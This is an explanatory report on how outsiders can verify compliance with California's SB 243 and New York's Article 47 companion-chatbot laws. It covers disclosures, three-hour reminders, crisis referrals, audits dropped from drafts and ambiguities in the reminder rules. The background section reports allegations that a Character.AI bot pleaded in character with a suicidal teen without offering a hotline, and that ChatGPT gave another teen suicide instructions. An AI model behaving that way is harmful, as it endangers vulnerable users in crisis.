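# Verifying compliance with California's and New York's 2025 companion-chatbot laws

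## What the two 2025 laws require, and who enforces them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. Some products are built for this purpose. Character.AI offers many characters, most of them written by other users, and Replika lets people choose their companion's role, with partner and spouse among the paid options. Other people use general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in much the same way, and Built In, a technology news site, counts both kinds as companion chatbots. It also cites a study in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis Assembly staff wrote for members before a vote, puts Character.AI's audience at more than 20 million people who spend around two hours a day on it, citing a statistics website.

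In 2025 New York and then California passed the first US state laws on companion chatbots. Both laws put duties on the operator, the company or person that makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. Under conditions that differ between the states, the operator must give an AI disclosure, a notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human. It must also repeat that notice to some or all users at least every three hours while an interaction continues (a three-hour reminder). When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must respond with a crisis referral, a message pointing to a hotline, text line or similar service. These messages appear in private conversations on the operator's own systems, so outsiders' ability to check compliance depends on what the two laws make operators publish or report, and on who can sue an operator.

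The laws followed a run of deaths and lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with Character.AI's chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that Character.AI neither alerted her nor offered help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts, according to *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The California Legislature's staff reproduced an exchange in which the chatbot answered one such message in character, pleading with him not to leave it, without mentioning a hotline. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, so no court will rule on her allegations. Character.AI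 has since entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Adam Raine's name also recurs in the California debate. He was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames Raine's misuse of it, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

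New York's law passed in May 2025 as part of the state budget, before the Raine suit was filed. It grew out of bills that Senator Kristen Gonzalez first introduced in 2024, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. In California, Garcia testified at several hearings. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote to every state legislator after learning of Raine's death, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

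### California: SB 243

The California Senate passed SB 243 by 33 votes to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, as Pluribus News reported in May 2025, although Padilla's office presented SB 243 as the first law of its kind in the nation. SB 243 was the first to include protections tailored to minors, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

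The statute, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), adds Sections 22601 to 22606 to the state's Business and Professions Code. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. The definition takes in any AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Three groups of products fall outside it:

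- bots whose only use is serving customers, running a business, supporting productivity or in-house research, or giving technical help
- video-game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotional responses

TechNet, a technology trade group, and other trade organisations objected that general-purpose models still met this definition. They asked whether a chatbot that plays the interviewer in a mock interview is meeting a social need. Their reading of the scope looks right based on the wording. Many people talk to ChatGPT about far more than work, so an exclusion for bots used "only" for such purposes fits it poorly. The California Legislature's staff distinguished ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from products marketed as companions, but they also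 listed a death involving ChatGPT among the incidents behind the bill. SB 243 creates no register of operators, so outsiders have no official list of the companies that must comply.

Section 22602 contains two disclosure duties that are easy to confuse. One applies to users of any age, but only where a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. The operator must then give a "clear and conspicuous" notification that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The section doesn't say when the operator must give this notice and doesn't require the operator to repeat it. (The staff analysis describes a notice at the beginning of any interaction, but the enacted law does not include those words.) An operator that labels its characters as AI on every screen can argue that no reasonable person would be misled and that it therefore owes adults no further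 notice. To prove a violation, a challenger must first show that a reasonable person would be misled despite the labels.

The other duty applies only to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, it must show them a notification that says the chatbot is artificial and not human and suggests taking a break. New York's law has no equivalent to this break reminder. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

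If a 15-year-old gives a true date of birth and chats without a pause from 4 p.m. to 11 p.m., SB 243 requires a reminder by 7 p.m. and another by 10 p.m. It requires none if the user is 21, or if the 15-year-old signed up as a 21-year-old and the operator does not know otherwise. A missing reminder therefore does not prove a violation without evidence of what the operator knew about the user's age, and that evidence is in the operator's records. The reminder must come "by default", which suggests that someone may switch it off, though the section does not specify who.

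The crisis rules cover users of every age. A companion chatbot may not engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses any of these. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website, and Section 22604 also requires it to tell users, wherever they access the product, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Anyone with a browser can check whether the protocol details and the warning are posted, but it is much harder to check whether the chatbot follows the protocol.

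From 1 July 2027, Section 22603 requires operators to report yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's Department of Public Health. Each operator must report how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year (the referral count), so the first count will cover 2026. It must also describe its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and its protocols for barring the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the statute does not define. The office then posts data from the reports online.

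The report contains no count of three-hour reminders or AI disclosures of any kind, and operators can't add one because Section 22603 limits the report to the listed items. That limit also excludes figures that would put the referral count in context, such as how many users an operator has or how many of them it knows to be minors. SB 243 gives the office no power to inspect an operator's records or fine anyone. The health department told the legislature that its existing staff could handle the work, which is consistent with collecting and posting data rather than checking it.

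SB 243 gives injured people a private right of action, meaning a statutory right to sue. Under Section 22605, a person who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and damages equal to their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 243 names no public enforcer, but it preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a prosecutor would have to rely on one of those.

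TechNet and its allies opposed this arrangement. They argued that it would expose operators to liability for trivial violations, such as a glitch that drops one three-hour notice, and that a single enforcer like the attorney general would be more consistent and could give companies guidance. The injury requirement partly addresses the concern about trivial violations. A user who missed one reminder and came to no harm would have trouble suing, and so would a researcher who documented the same failure with a test account (an account operated as if by an ordinary user, to record what the chatbot does). The concern about cost is stronger, because the statute does not explain how to count violations. In the seven-hour example above, two missing reminders might mean $1,000 or $2,000, depending on whether they count as one violation or two. If a teenager chatted like that every day for a month,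 the higher count could bring the total to about $60,000.

### New York: Article 47

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 as Article 47 of the General Business Law, Sections 1700 to 1704. It calls companion chatbots "AI companions", and New York State's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines them more narrowly than California's law does. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their private lives, but never raises feelings first, is arguably not covered.

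The exclusions also help general-purpose products. Article 47 exempts customer-service systems, internal business systems, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI would have a better case under that wording than under California's "only". The same chatbot could therefore be covered in California but not in New York. An outside tester who finds no reminder in New York first has to show that the product is an AI companion. Article 47 also defines a user as someone who uses an AI companion for personal use within the state, so an operator could argue that a researcher's account does not qualify.

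For covered products, New York's notice duty is simpler than California's. New York State's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a clear and conspicuous notification, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. Every user, adult or minor, must receive it at the beginning of any interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, regardless of what the operator knew or whether a reasonable person would be misled.

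The opening notice "need not exceed once per day", though the operator may show it more often. If someone opens the app four times in a day for twenty minutes each time, the operator only has to show one notice. If someone starts at six in the evening and continues until one in the morning, the operator has to show one at the start, another by nine and another by midnight. Neither state's law defines when an interaction is "continuing", so it is unclear under both whether a break for dinner restarts the three-hour period.

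New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion unless it contains a protocol to take "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by a user. When the system detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline or a crisis text line. California's section focuses on the chatbot's output and requires detection only by implication, through the duty to refer. New York's section requires detection explicitly, but only reasonable efforts at it. A transcript in which the chatbot missed a plain statement of suicidal intent would be evidence against an operator in either state, but it would not settle the matter in New York, because a reasonable system can still miss some messages. The system's performance across many conversations would settle it, but Article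 47 does not require operators to measure or disclose that performance.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's rules. Under *Section 1703 Enforcement* (New York State, 2025), the attorney general may sue on "evidence satisfactory to them" that an operator has broken the law or is about to. The suit can seek an order to stop, civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for a violation, and other remedies the court finds appropriate. Penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. If the court counted days and ignored the number of users, the maximum penalty for one year-long violation would be about $5.5 million. The section does not specify another way to count.

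Article 47 gives users and their families no right to sue, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. When the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul sent companies an open letter about their new duties, and Attorney General Letitia James promised in the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* not to hesitate to hold them accountable. Article 47 does not require operators to file a report, publish their protocol or keep a record of the notices they showed, so her office has to find its evidence elsewhere.

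### The two laws side by side

The table gives both laws as enacted in 2025.

| | California (SB 243) | New York (Article 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets three-hour reminders | Users the operator knows are minors | All users |
| What the reminder conveys | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human; take a break | The user is not communicating with a human |
| How often | At least every three hours of a continuing interaction | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours of a continuing interaction |
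| Other AI disclosure | To known minors always; to anyone else only where a reasonable person would be misled | None |
| Crisis referral | When a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | When the system detects suicidal ideation or self-harm, with reasonable efforts to detect it |
| What operators publish | Details of the crisis protocol | Nothing |
| What operators report | Yearly from 1 July 2027: number of crisis referrals, and crisis protocols | Nothing |
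| To whom they report | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | No one |
| Independent audit | None | None |
| Who can sue | A person injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| For how much | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees | Up to $15,000 per day |

Only California's law requires reports and lets private individuals sue. Neither law requires an independent audit, meaning a compliance check by an outside party with access to the operator's records and systems. California's bill required one until lawmakers removed the requirement in September 2025.

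The reminders are the hardest requirement to verify from reported data. New York, where every user should see them, collects no figures. California will collect only the number of crisis referrals, so the reports that operators file under SB 243 won't reveal whether any teenager was ever shown a three-hour reminder.

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026), and replaces them with a longer set of child-safety rules. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). New York has added a second law, Article 48, which bans certain chatbot features for minors. The later dates below come from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*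 and, for Article 48, from Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

- 9 May 2025: New York enacts Article 47 as part of its budget.
- 13 October 2025: Newsom signs SB 243.
- 5 November 2025: Article 47 takes effect.
- 1 January 2026: SB 243 takes effect, apart from the yearly reports.
- 10 September 2026: Newsom signs Adam's Law.
- 28 October 2026: Hochul signs Article 48.
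- 1 January 2027: Adam's Law and Article 48 take effect.
- 1 July 2027: SB 243's yearly reports begin, and most duties under Adam's Law start to apply.
- 1 January 2029: the first independent child-safety audits under Adam's Law fall due for chatbots already on the market.

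## 2025: the checks that were dropped before the laws passed

Drafts of SB 243 required outside audits from 30 January 2025, when Padilla introduced the bill, until 4 September, six days before the Assembly passed it. The September amendments also removed the two figures that operators would have had to report and substituted a different one. In New York, a March 2025 bill specified the exact wording of the notice and let injured people sue, but the budget included neither provision. On most points, an outsider could have checked compliance with the early drafts more easily than with the laws that passed.

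### SB 243, version by version

CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a page in the Californian news site's legislative database, collects all eight versions of the bill along with the analyses that staff wrote before each vote. The January version was narrower than the law Newsom signed. It covered only characters that users had created, most of its protections applied to minors, and it contained neither a crisis referral nor a right to sue. But it demanded more evidence from operators. They had to submit their platforms to regular audits by a third party, and every year they had to send the State Department of Health Care Services four figures:

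- how often they had detected suicidal ideation in minor users
- how often a minor in whom they had detected it attempted suicide
- how often such a minor died by suicide
- how often a chatbot had brought up suicidal ideation or actions with a user

On 24 March Padilla removed the figures on suicide attempts and deaths from the bill, added the crisis referral and allowed private lawsuits. On 28 March he extended most of the bill from minors to all users. They would see a notice at the start of an interaction and again at least every three hours, and operators would count suicidal ideation in users of any age.

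The audit clause grew stronger over the following months. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, an analysis for the hearing of 8 April, staff suggested that Padilla specify an independent third party to make the assessment more objective. They also noted that the bill gave the department no instructions for using the reports. On 21 April Padilla amended the bill to send the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and require it to post the data. On 3 July he added the word "independent" and required operators to publish a summary of the audit results.

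| Text dated | Audit | Figures to report each year | Three-hour reminder | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | By a third party | Suicidal ideation detected in minors; attempts and deaths among those minors; times a chatbot raised suicide | None (notices "periodically") | No |
| 24 March | By a third party | Suicidal ideation detected in minors; times a chatbot raised suicide | None (notices "periodically") | Yes |
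| 28 March | By a third party | Suicidal ideation detected in any user; times a chatbot raised suicide | All users | Yes |
| 21 April | By a third party | Same two figures, which the state posts online | All users | Yes |
| 3 July | By an independent third party, with a public summary | Same two figures | All users | Yes |
| 4 September | None | Crisis referrals issued | Known minors | Yes |

Even the July clause did not say how often "regular" audits had to happen, who was qualified to audit a chatbot, or what standard the auditor should apply. A separate bill, AB 1405, would have set minimum standards for AI auditors, but it was still pending that August. The public would have seen only a "high-level summary" of the findings, and no state body would have received them in full. An operator could probably have satisfied the clause with a brief review and a few reassuring sentences on its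 website.

Still, the audit had to cover compliance with the whole chapter, including the three-hour reminders. No version of SB 243 required operators to count reminders, so the audit was the only routine check on them that the bill ever contained. Removing it left lawsuits as the only check.

### What the removed figures would have shown

The January figures on attempts and deaths would have let readers compare those outcomes with detections of suicidal ideation. If an operator had reported 10,000 detections in minors and 20 attempts, that would be one known attempt for every 500 detections. But the ratio would have been a poor guide to risk, because the bill counted detections rather than people, so a teenager who wrote fifty such messages might be counted fifty times. Operators also see conversations but not hospital or coroners' records, so they would have missed many attempts and some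 deaths, and an operator that tried to find out about them would have looked worse than one that didn't. Padilla removed these figures two weeks before the first committee analysis, which discussed only the two that remained.

The count of detections was more practical. A reader who found an operator's number of users elsewhere could have used the count to calculate a rate. For example, 50,000 detections among 2 million users would be 25 per 1,000, which the reader could have compared with a rival's rate or the next year's. A low rate might have meant that the operator's users were less troubled or that its system missed more of what they wrote. The reader could not have told which, because the count left out every message the system failed to flag. An auditor who could read a sample of conversations might have found those messages.

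The other July figure, the number of times a chatbot itself raised suicide, measured the product's behaviour rather than the users'. If the same operator had reported 500 such cases, that would have been one for every hundred detections. Readers could also have seen whether the number fell after the operator changed its safeguards. The enacted law requires a protocol for preventing this kind of content, but the yearly report doesn't include how often it still appears.

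Operators might have disagreed about what to count, however, because two Assembly committees read the phrase differently. Judiciary Committee staff thought it meant conversations about suicide that the chatbot started. Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff also included any case where the chatbot "references suicide-related content". A crisis referral would count under that reading, so an operator that referred every user in danger to a hotline would have reported an alarming total.

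No version of the bill required operators to report both detections and crisis referrals. If the September amendments had added the referral count and kept the detection count, anyone could have compared the two. If an operator had reported 50,000 detections and 45,000 referrals, for example, up to a tenth of the detected messages would have gone without a referral, or some referrals would have answered several messages. Readers would have had a reason to ask the operator about the gap.

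### The arguments over audits, reports and lawsuits

Supporters considered the reports important. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, endorsed the bill on 3 February, saying it would increase transparency and make operators report harm. In a letter, the California State Association of Psychiatrists singled out the yearly figures on suicidal ideation among minors, which it expected to help policymakers and mental health professionals understand how chatbots affect young people. The Senate's final analysis still quoted that letter on 11 September, a week after amendments had removed those figures from the bill.

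The opposing coalition, which included TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), focused mostly on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. In its letter, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the coalition argued that reports and audits would "add significant costs for general purpose AI models" without much reducing risk or helping users. It considered periodic reminders unnecessary because these models are less likely than a realistic character to deceive anyone, and because a 2018 California law already dealt with deceptive bots. It also objected that duties toward minors would force companies to determine users' ages, which it called costly and intrusive.

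The committee's staff answered most of this. They wrote that people who know they are talking to a machine still form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots, so deception was not the main concern. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems that detect suicidal ideation and direct users to help, so staff thought it reasonable to assume the companies also tracked how often those systems were triggered. Staff conceded that audits might cost money but argued that they ensure companies "aren't grading their own homework".

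The staff had the better argument on reporting. Sending the state a number that a company already logs should cost little, although the staff assumed, without showing, that companies do log it. The dispute over audits is harder to judge because neither side estimated what one would cost. The clause was too vague for anyone to do so confidently, since a short annual check of the settings and a months-long review of conversations would both have counted as an audit.

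Another objection was based on free-speech law. In the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025), written for the 15 July hearing, staff compared the two reported figures with the reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In that 2024 case, a federal appeals court blocked key parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court treated the reports as compelled speech about content, which a state can require only if it has a compelling interest and no less burdensome way to serve it. SB 243 would similarly have made companies identify and count what people said about suicide. The staff also saw differences that favoured the bill, because it required less, did not cover political speech and served suicide prevention, which they considered a clearly compelling interest.

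According to the analysis, Padilla had expressed interest in narrowing the language on reports. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) adds that at the hearing he himself raised possible constitutional problems and the chance that federal law would override the bill. The staff were less worried about the three-hour reminders, which they expected to survive a court challenge because courts usually let a state require short, factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Their constitutional discussion did not mention the audit.

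The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, criticized the crisis protocol requirement. It accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but argued that operators could not tell what protocol would satisfy the law. This vagueness also makes compliance hard to verify, because outsiders have no legal standard to measure a protocol against.

Besides complaining about trivial violations, the coalition argued that private lawsuits encourage settlements that stay out of public view, while judgments won by a single public enforcer would teach other companies what the law requires. The Judiciary Committee's staff pointed to the requirement that a plaintiff have suffered an injury, such as a mental health episode after a chatbot omitted the crisis referral. That requirement limits the cost to companies, but it means lawsuits can test compliance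 only after someone has been hurt. The reports and audits were the parts of the bill that could have exposed a failure earlier.

### The amendments of 4 September

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the July text, which still included the audit and both figures, on 29 August. On 4 September the Assembly amended the bill on the floor. The bill's history lists no committee hearing after that. The Assembly passed the new text on 10 September, and the Senate agreed to it the next day.

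The amendments changed much more than the audit. They limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, exempted certain video-game characters and smart speakers, deleted a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, and postponed the first reports to July 2027. They also added duties, including the break reminder, the limits on sexual content for minors and the requirement to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods. The changes came so quickly that one Assembly analysis of the September text still listed three-hour reminders for adults whom the chatbot might mislead. A revised analysis corrected the error.

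That revised analysis described the amendments as replacing third-party audits with self-reporting, but the bill had already required self-reporting since January. The Senate's analysis of 11 September also noted the audits' removal. Neither document gives a reason for it, nor do the earlier committee analyses or the bill's official history.

There is at least a plausible explanation for the two figures. A referral count covers messages the operator itself sends, so it moves the report away from counting what users and chatbots say about suicide, which the Judiciary Committee's staff had raised as a problem in July. The explanation is imperfect, since the September text also requires operators to describe their protocols for handling the subject, and the law in *X Corp.* ran into legal trouble partly because it required companies to disclose their policies on speech.

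The audit's removal fits the coalition's demands, but no document in the bill's file connects the two. The revised Assembly analysis omits the coalition's earlier objections to notices, reports and audits but still includes its objections to the bill's scope and to private lawsuits. Padilla came closest to a public explanation in comments quoted in KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). In those comments, he called the bill a first step and said he needed the legislature's support and the governor's signature, but he did not mention the audit.

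Some supporters left over the changes. On 7 September Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, withdrew the backing of Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group. The letter gives four reasons:

- weaker notifications and weak protection from sexual content, with duties that depend on actual knowledge of a user's age
- the exemptions for video games and smart speakers
- the loss of the independent audits
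- the wait until July 2027 for the first reports

Haworth argued that the bill would now give parents "a false sense of protection" and set a bad precedent for other states. The point about age matters especially for verification, because an operator that avoids learning its users' ages also avoids the reminder duty.

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew its support, KFI AM 640 reported, citing the Sacramento Bee. The legislature's lists of supporters are consistent with this. The list for the July hearing named eight organisations, and the Senate's list of 10 September named three: the psychiatrists' association, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy. But a group could be missing from a list without having changed its mind. The Transparency Coalition disappeared from the Senate's list, but the Assembly's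 analysis of the September text still quoted it in support.

Industry opinion moved the other way. CalMatters (2025) reported that CCIA first opposed SB 243 but later supported it, praising the final version for avoiding "an overbroad ban on AI products". Senate staff still listed CCIA among the opponents on 10 September, so either the switch came late or the staff missed it.

Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight focused on a rival bill, AB 1064. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. On 19 September, CCIA (2025) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, objecting to its vague definitions and unreasonable standards for what a company should know. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, hours after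 signing SB 243 (Newsday, 2025). He wrote that he shared the author's goal, but that the bill's broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all.

### New York: from A6767 to the budget

The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), which Assemblymember Vanel introduced on 13 March 2025, is an earlier draft of New York's law. It has the same article number and title as the enacted law, and its heading contains a blank "Part __", which suggests that it was drafted with the budget in mind. Like the enacted law, it required no audits, reports or published protocols, so New York had fewer checks to drop than California.

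A6767 did require operators to tell users that the companion "is a computer program and not a human being" and that it cannot feel human emotion. The notice had to be spoken, or shown in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. A tester could have compared a screenshot with the statute word for word. Under the enacted standard, "clear and conspicuous", a tester can record what appeared on the screen, but whether a line of small grey text complies is a matter of judgement.

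The looser wording lets operators choose a type size that suits a watch, a phone or a laptop, and phrase the notice in language their users will read. But the budget text also omits the sentence about emotion, which was arguably the more useful half. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores explained that people who know they are talking to an AI still start treating it as if it had feelings, and that the reminder is meant to interrupt this. Telling users that they are not communicating with a human addresses that problem only indirectly.

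The crisis protocol also became narrower. A6767 covered possible physical or financial harm to other people as well as suicidal ideation and self-harm, and it lacked the "reasonable efforts" limit that now helps operators excuse missed messages.

A6767 also defined a user more broadly, as anyone who used an AI companion within the state except the operator and its agents and affiliates. The enacted law refers to personal use. A researcher with a test account in New York would almost certainly have qualified as a user under the March text.

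Finally, A6767 would have left enforcement to the people harmed. Anyone physically injured through self-harm, or harmed physically or financially by another person, could have sued over a violation of the protocol or notice rules. The budget gave enforcement to the attorney general instead. When the budget passed in May, Gothamist reported the attorney general's role but gave no reason for the change or for dropping the fixed wording.

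## From November 2025: what would show that a three-hour reminder was given

New York's reminder rule has applied since 5 November 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026. Both require a notice at least every three hours while an interaction continues, but neither law defines when the three hours start or whether the count stops when the user takes a break. Two people reviewing the same chat could therefore disagree about whether the operator owed a reminder.

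### Starting and stopping the clock

Section 1702, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires a first notice "at the beginning of any AI companion interaction". An interaction might begin when the user opens the app, picks a character or sends a message. These are usually a few minutes apart, and a tester can remove the difference by sending a message as soon as the app opens. A bigger problem is that this first notice need not appear more than once per day, and a day could mean a calendar date or 24 hours. If someone gets a notice at 9 p.m. on Monday and opens the app again at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the operator must give another if a day means a calendar date, but not if it means 24 hours.

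Pauses matter more because New York's law does not specify how to tell when one interaction ends and another begins, according to *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk. California's law does not specify this either, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's later summary of it repeats the phrase "continuing companion chatbot interactions" without explaining it.

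Other law firms' paraphrases of the rules could give different results. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) describes a reminder after three hours of "continuous use", which a break would seem to interrupt. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) refers to "ongoing interactions", which might survive a break. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* refers to "extended sessions". The firms may not have intended these differences, and their summaries don't bind a court.

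Suppose a user chats for 100 minutes, from 4:00 to 5:40 p.m., takes a 20-minute break, and then chats for another 100 minutes, until 7:40.

| Reading of "continuing" | How the time adds up | Reminder due by |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction lasts through a short break | 180 minutes pass on the clock, including the break | 7:00 p.m. |
| Only time spent chatting counts | 100 minutes before the break and 80 after it | 7:20 p.m. |
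| The break ends the interaction | Neither chat reaches 180 minutes | No reminder due |

If no reminder has appeared by 7:40, the operator has broken the rule under the first two readings but complied under the third. If a reminder appears at 7:15, it is late under the first reading and early under the second. In New York, the third reading would make the 6 p.m. chat a new interaction, but the operator would not have to show another opening notice because the user has already seen one that day.

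The third reading seems the weakest for a break this short. If an operator could treat five minutes of silence as the end of an interaction, someone who chatted all night but took a five-minute break every two hours would never see a reminder. Legislators who wanted to interrupt long conversations are unlikely to have meant that. Some pauses must end an interaction, though, since few people would count Monday's chat and Tuesday's as one, and a court would have to choose the cut-off. An operator can avoid the dispute by counting from the first message and ignoring short breaks, because a reminder at 7 p.m. satisfies all three readings.

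A shorter interval would also make the dispute matter less. Connecticut has required hourly notices for minors since October 2026, and Washington will require them from January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. Under an hourly rule, a teenager in the example would be due a reminder during each 100-minute chat, whichever reading a court adopted. The intervals in the chatbot bills that Gluck and Fryc track for the Future of Privacy Forum range from 30 minutes to a day.

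The same user might also switch characters partway through. If every character has its own clock, someone could spend 90 minutes with each of four characters and go six hours without a reminder. The wording of both laws suggests a single clock for each user. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a "system", which would normally include every character on a platform, and California's duty covers a user's "interactions" in the plural, but neither text settles the matter. The California Legislature was more careful in Adam's Law, which limits a child's total daily time across all the chatbots under one operator's control.

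A similar problem arises when someone uses more than one device. The operator can add up time on a phone and a laptop if the user logs in to the same account on both, but a user who logs in on only one may look like two people.

### What counts as a notice

Neither law defines "clear and conspicuous". Cunningham, Witt and Acheson (2026), in *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, list its meaning among the questions that operators in New York must work out for themselves. The lack of a definition is awkward for voice calls. New York allows a spoken or a written notice, so on-screen text is a permitted form even during a call, but it is hardly conspicuous while the user is holding the phone to their ear.

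It is also unclear whether a permanent label, such as a line under the chat box stating that the character is an AI, meets the requirement. An operator could argue that the label is always on the screen, including at the three-hour mark. The *Conversational AI Services Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would accept either a persistent visible disclaimer or one that appears after every three hours of continuous interaction. New York and California don't offer that choice, and it would be odd to set an interval if an unchanging label could satisfy it. The operator's argument is weakest in California, where the notice must also remind the minor to take a break. In New York it is at least arguable, so a tester who finds a permanent label but no fresh notice should report both facts before alleging a violation.

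*Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Legislature's enacted text of SB 243, requires the reminder only "by default", so a 15-year-old may be able to turn it off. A recording without any reminder may therefore show only that the teenager did so. Adam's Law lets only a parent change its default settings for children, but SB 243 has no such limit. New York's rule doesn't include the words "by default", so an operator there that let users turn the notices off would probably be breaking the law.

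### What the operator knew about the user's age

New York's reminder requirement applies to users of any age, so once a tester has shown that the law covers a product, three hours of continuous use without a notice are enough to suggest a violation. In California, a missing notice could be a violation, or the user could be a teenager who signed up as an adult, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

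ZwillGen expected operators to learn much of what they know about users' ages through another California law, AB 1043. The law requires operating systems and app stores to collect users' age information, and apps to request a user's age range when the user downloads and launches them. The operator must treat that age range as the main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing information" that the range is wrong. A year of messages about ninth-grade homework might qualify, although the law doesn't list examples.

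AB 1043 does not clearly apply to chatbots opened in a browser. An operator might therefore know a teenager's age on a phone but not on a laptop, unless it links the two devices through an account, as ZwillGen recommends. As enacted, AB 1043 starts on 1 January 2027, the same day that California's three-hour rule ends. Throughout 2026, operators have had to rely on the birth dates users enter, their own age checks and whatever users reveal in conversation.

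### The records that would settle it

An auditor with access to the operator's systems could resolve most of these doubts. The necessary records are fairly ordinary:

- session times: the time of each message, with the device and character, so that the auditor can apply any reading of "continuing"
- notice times: when the system issued each reminder, and its exact wording
- age status: what the operator believed about the user's age at that moment, and why
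- display state: whether the notice appeared on the screen or played aloud, for how long, and whether the user had turned reminders off

Whether the app displayed the reminder is easy to overlook. A server might record that it sent a reminder at 7 p.m. even though an outdated version of the app never showed it.

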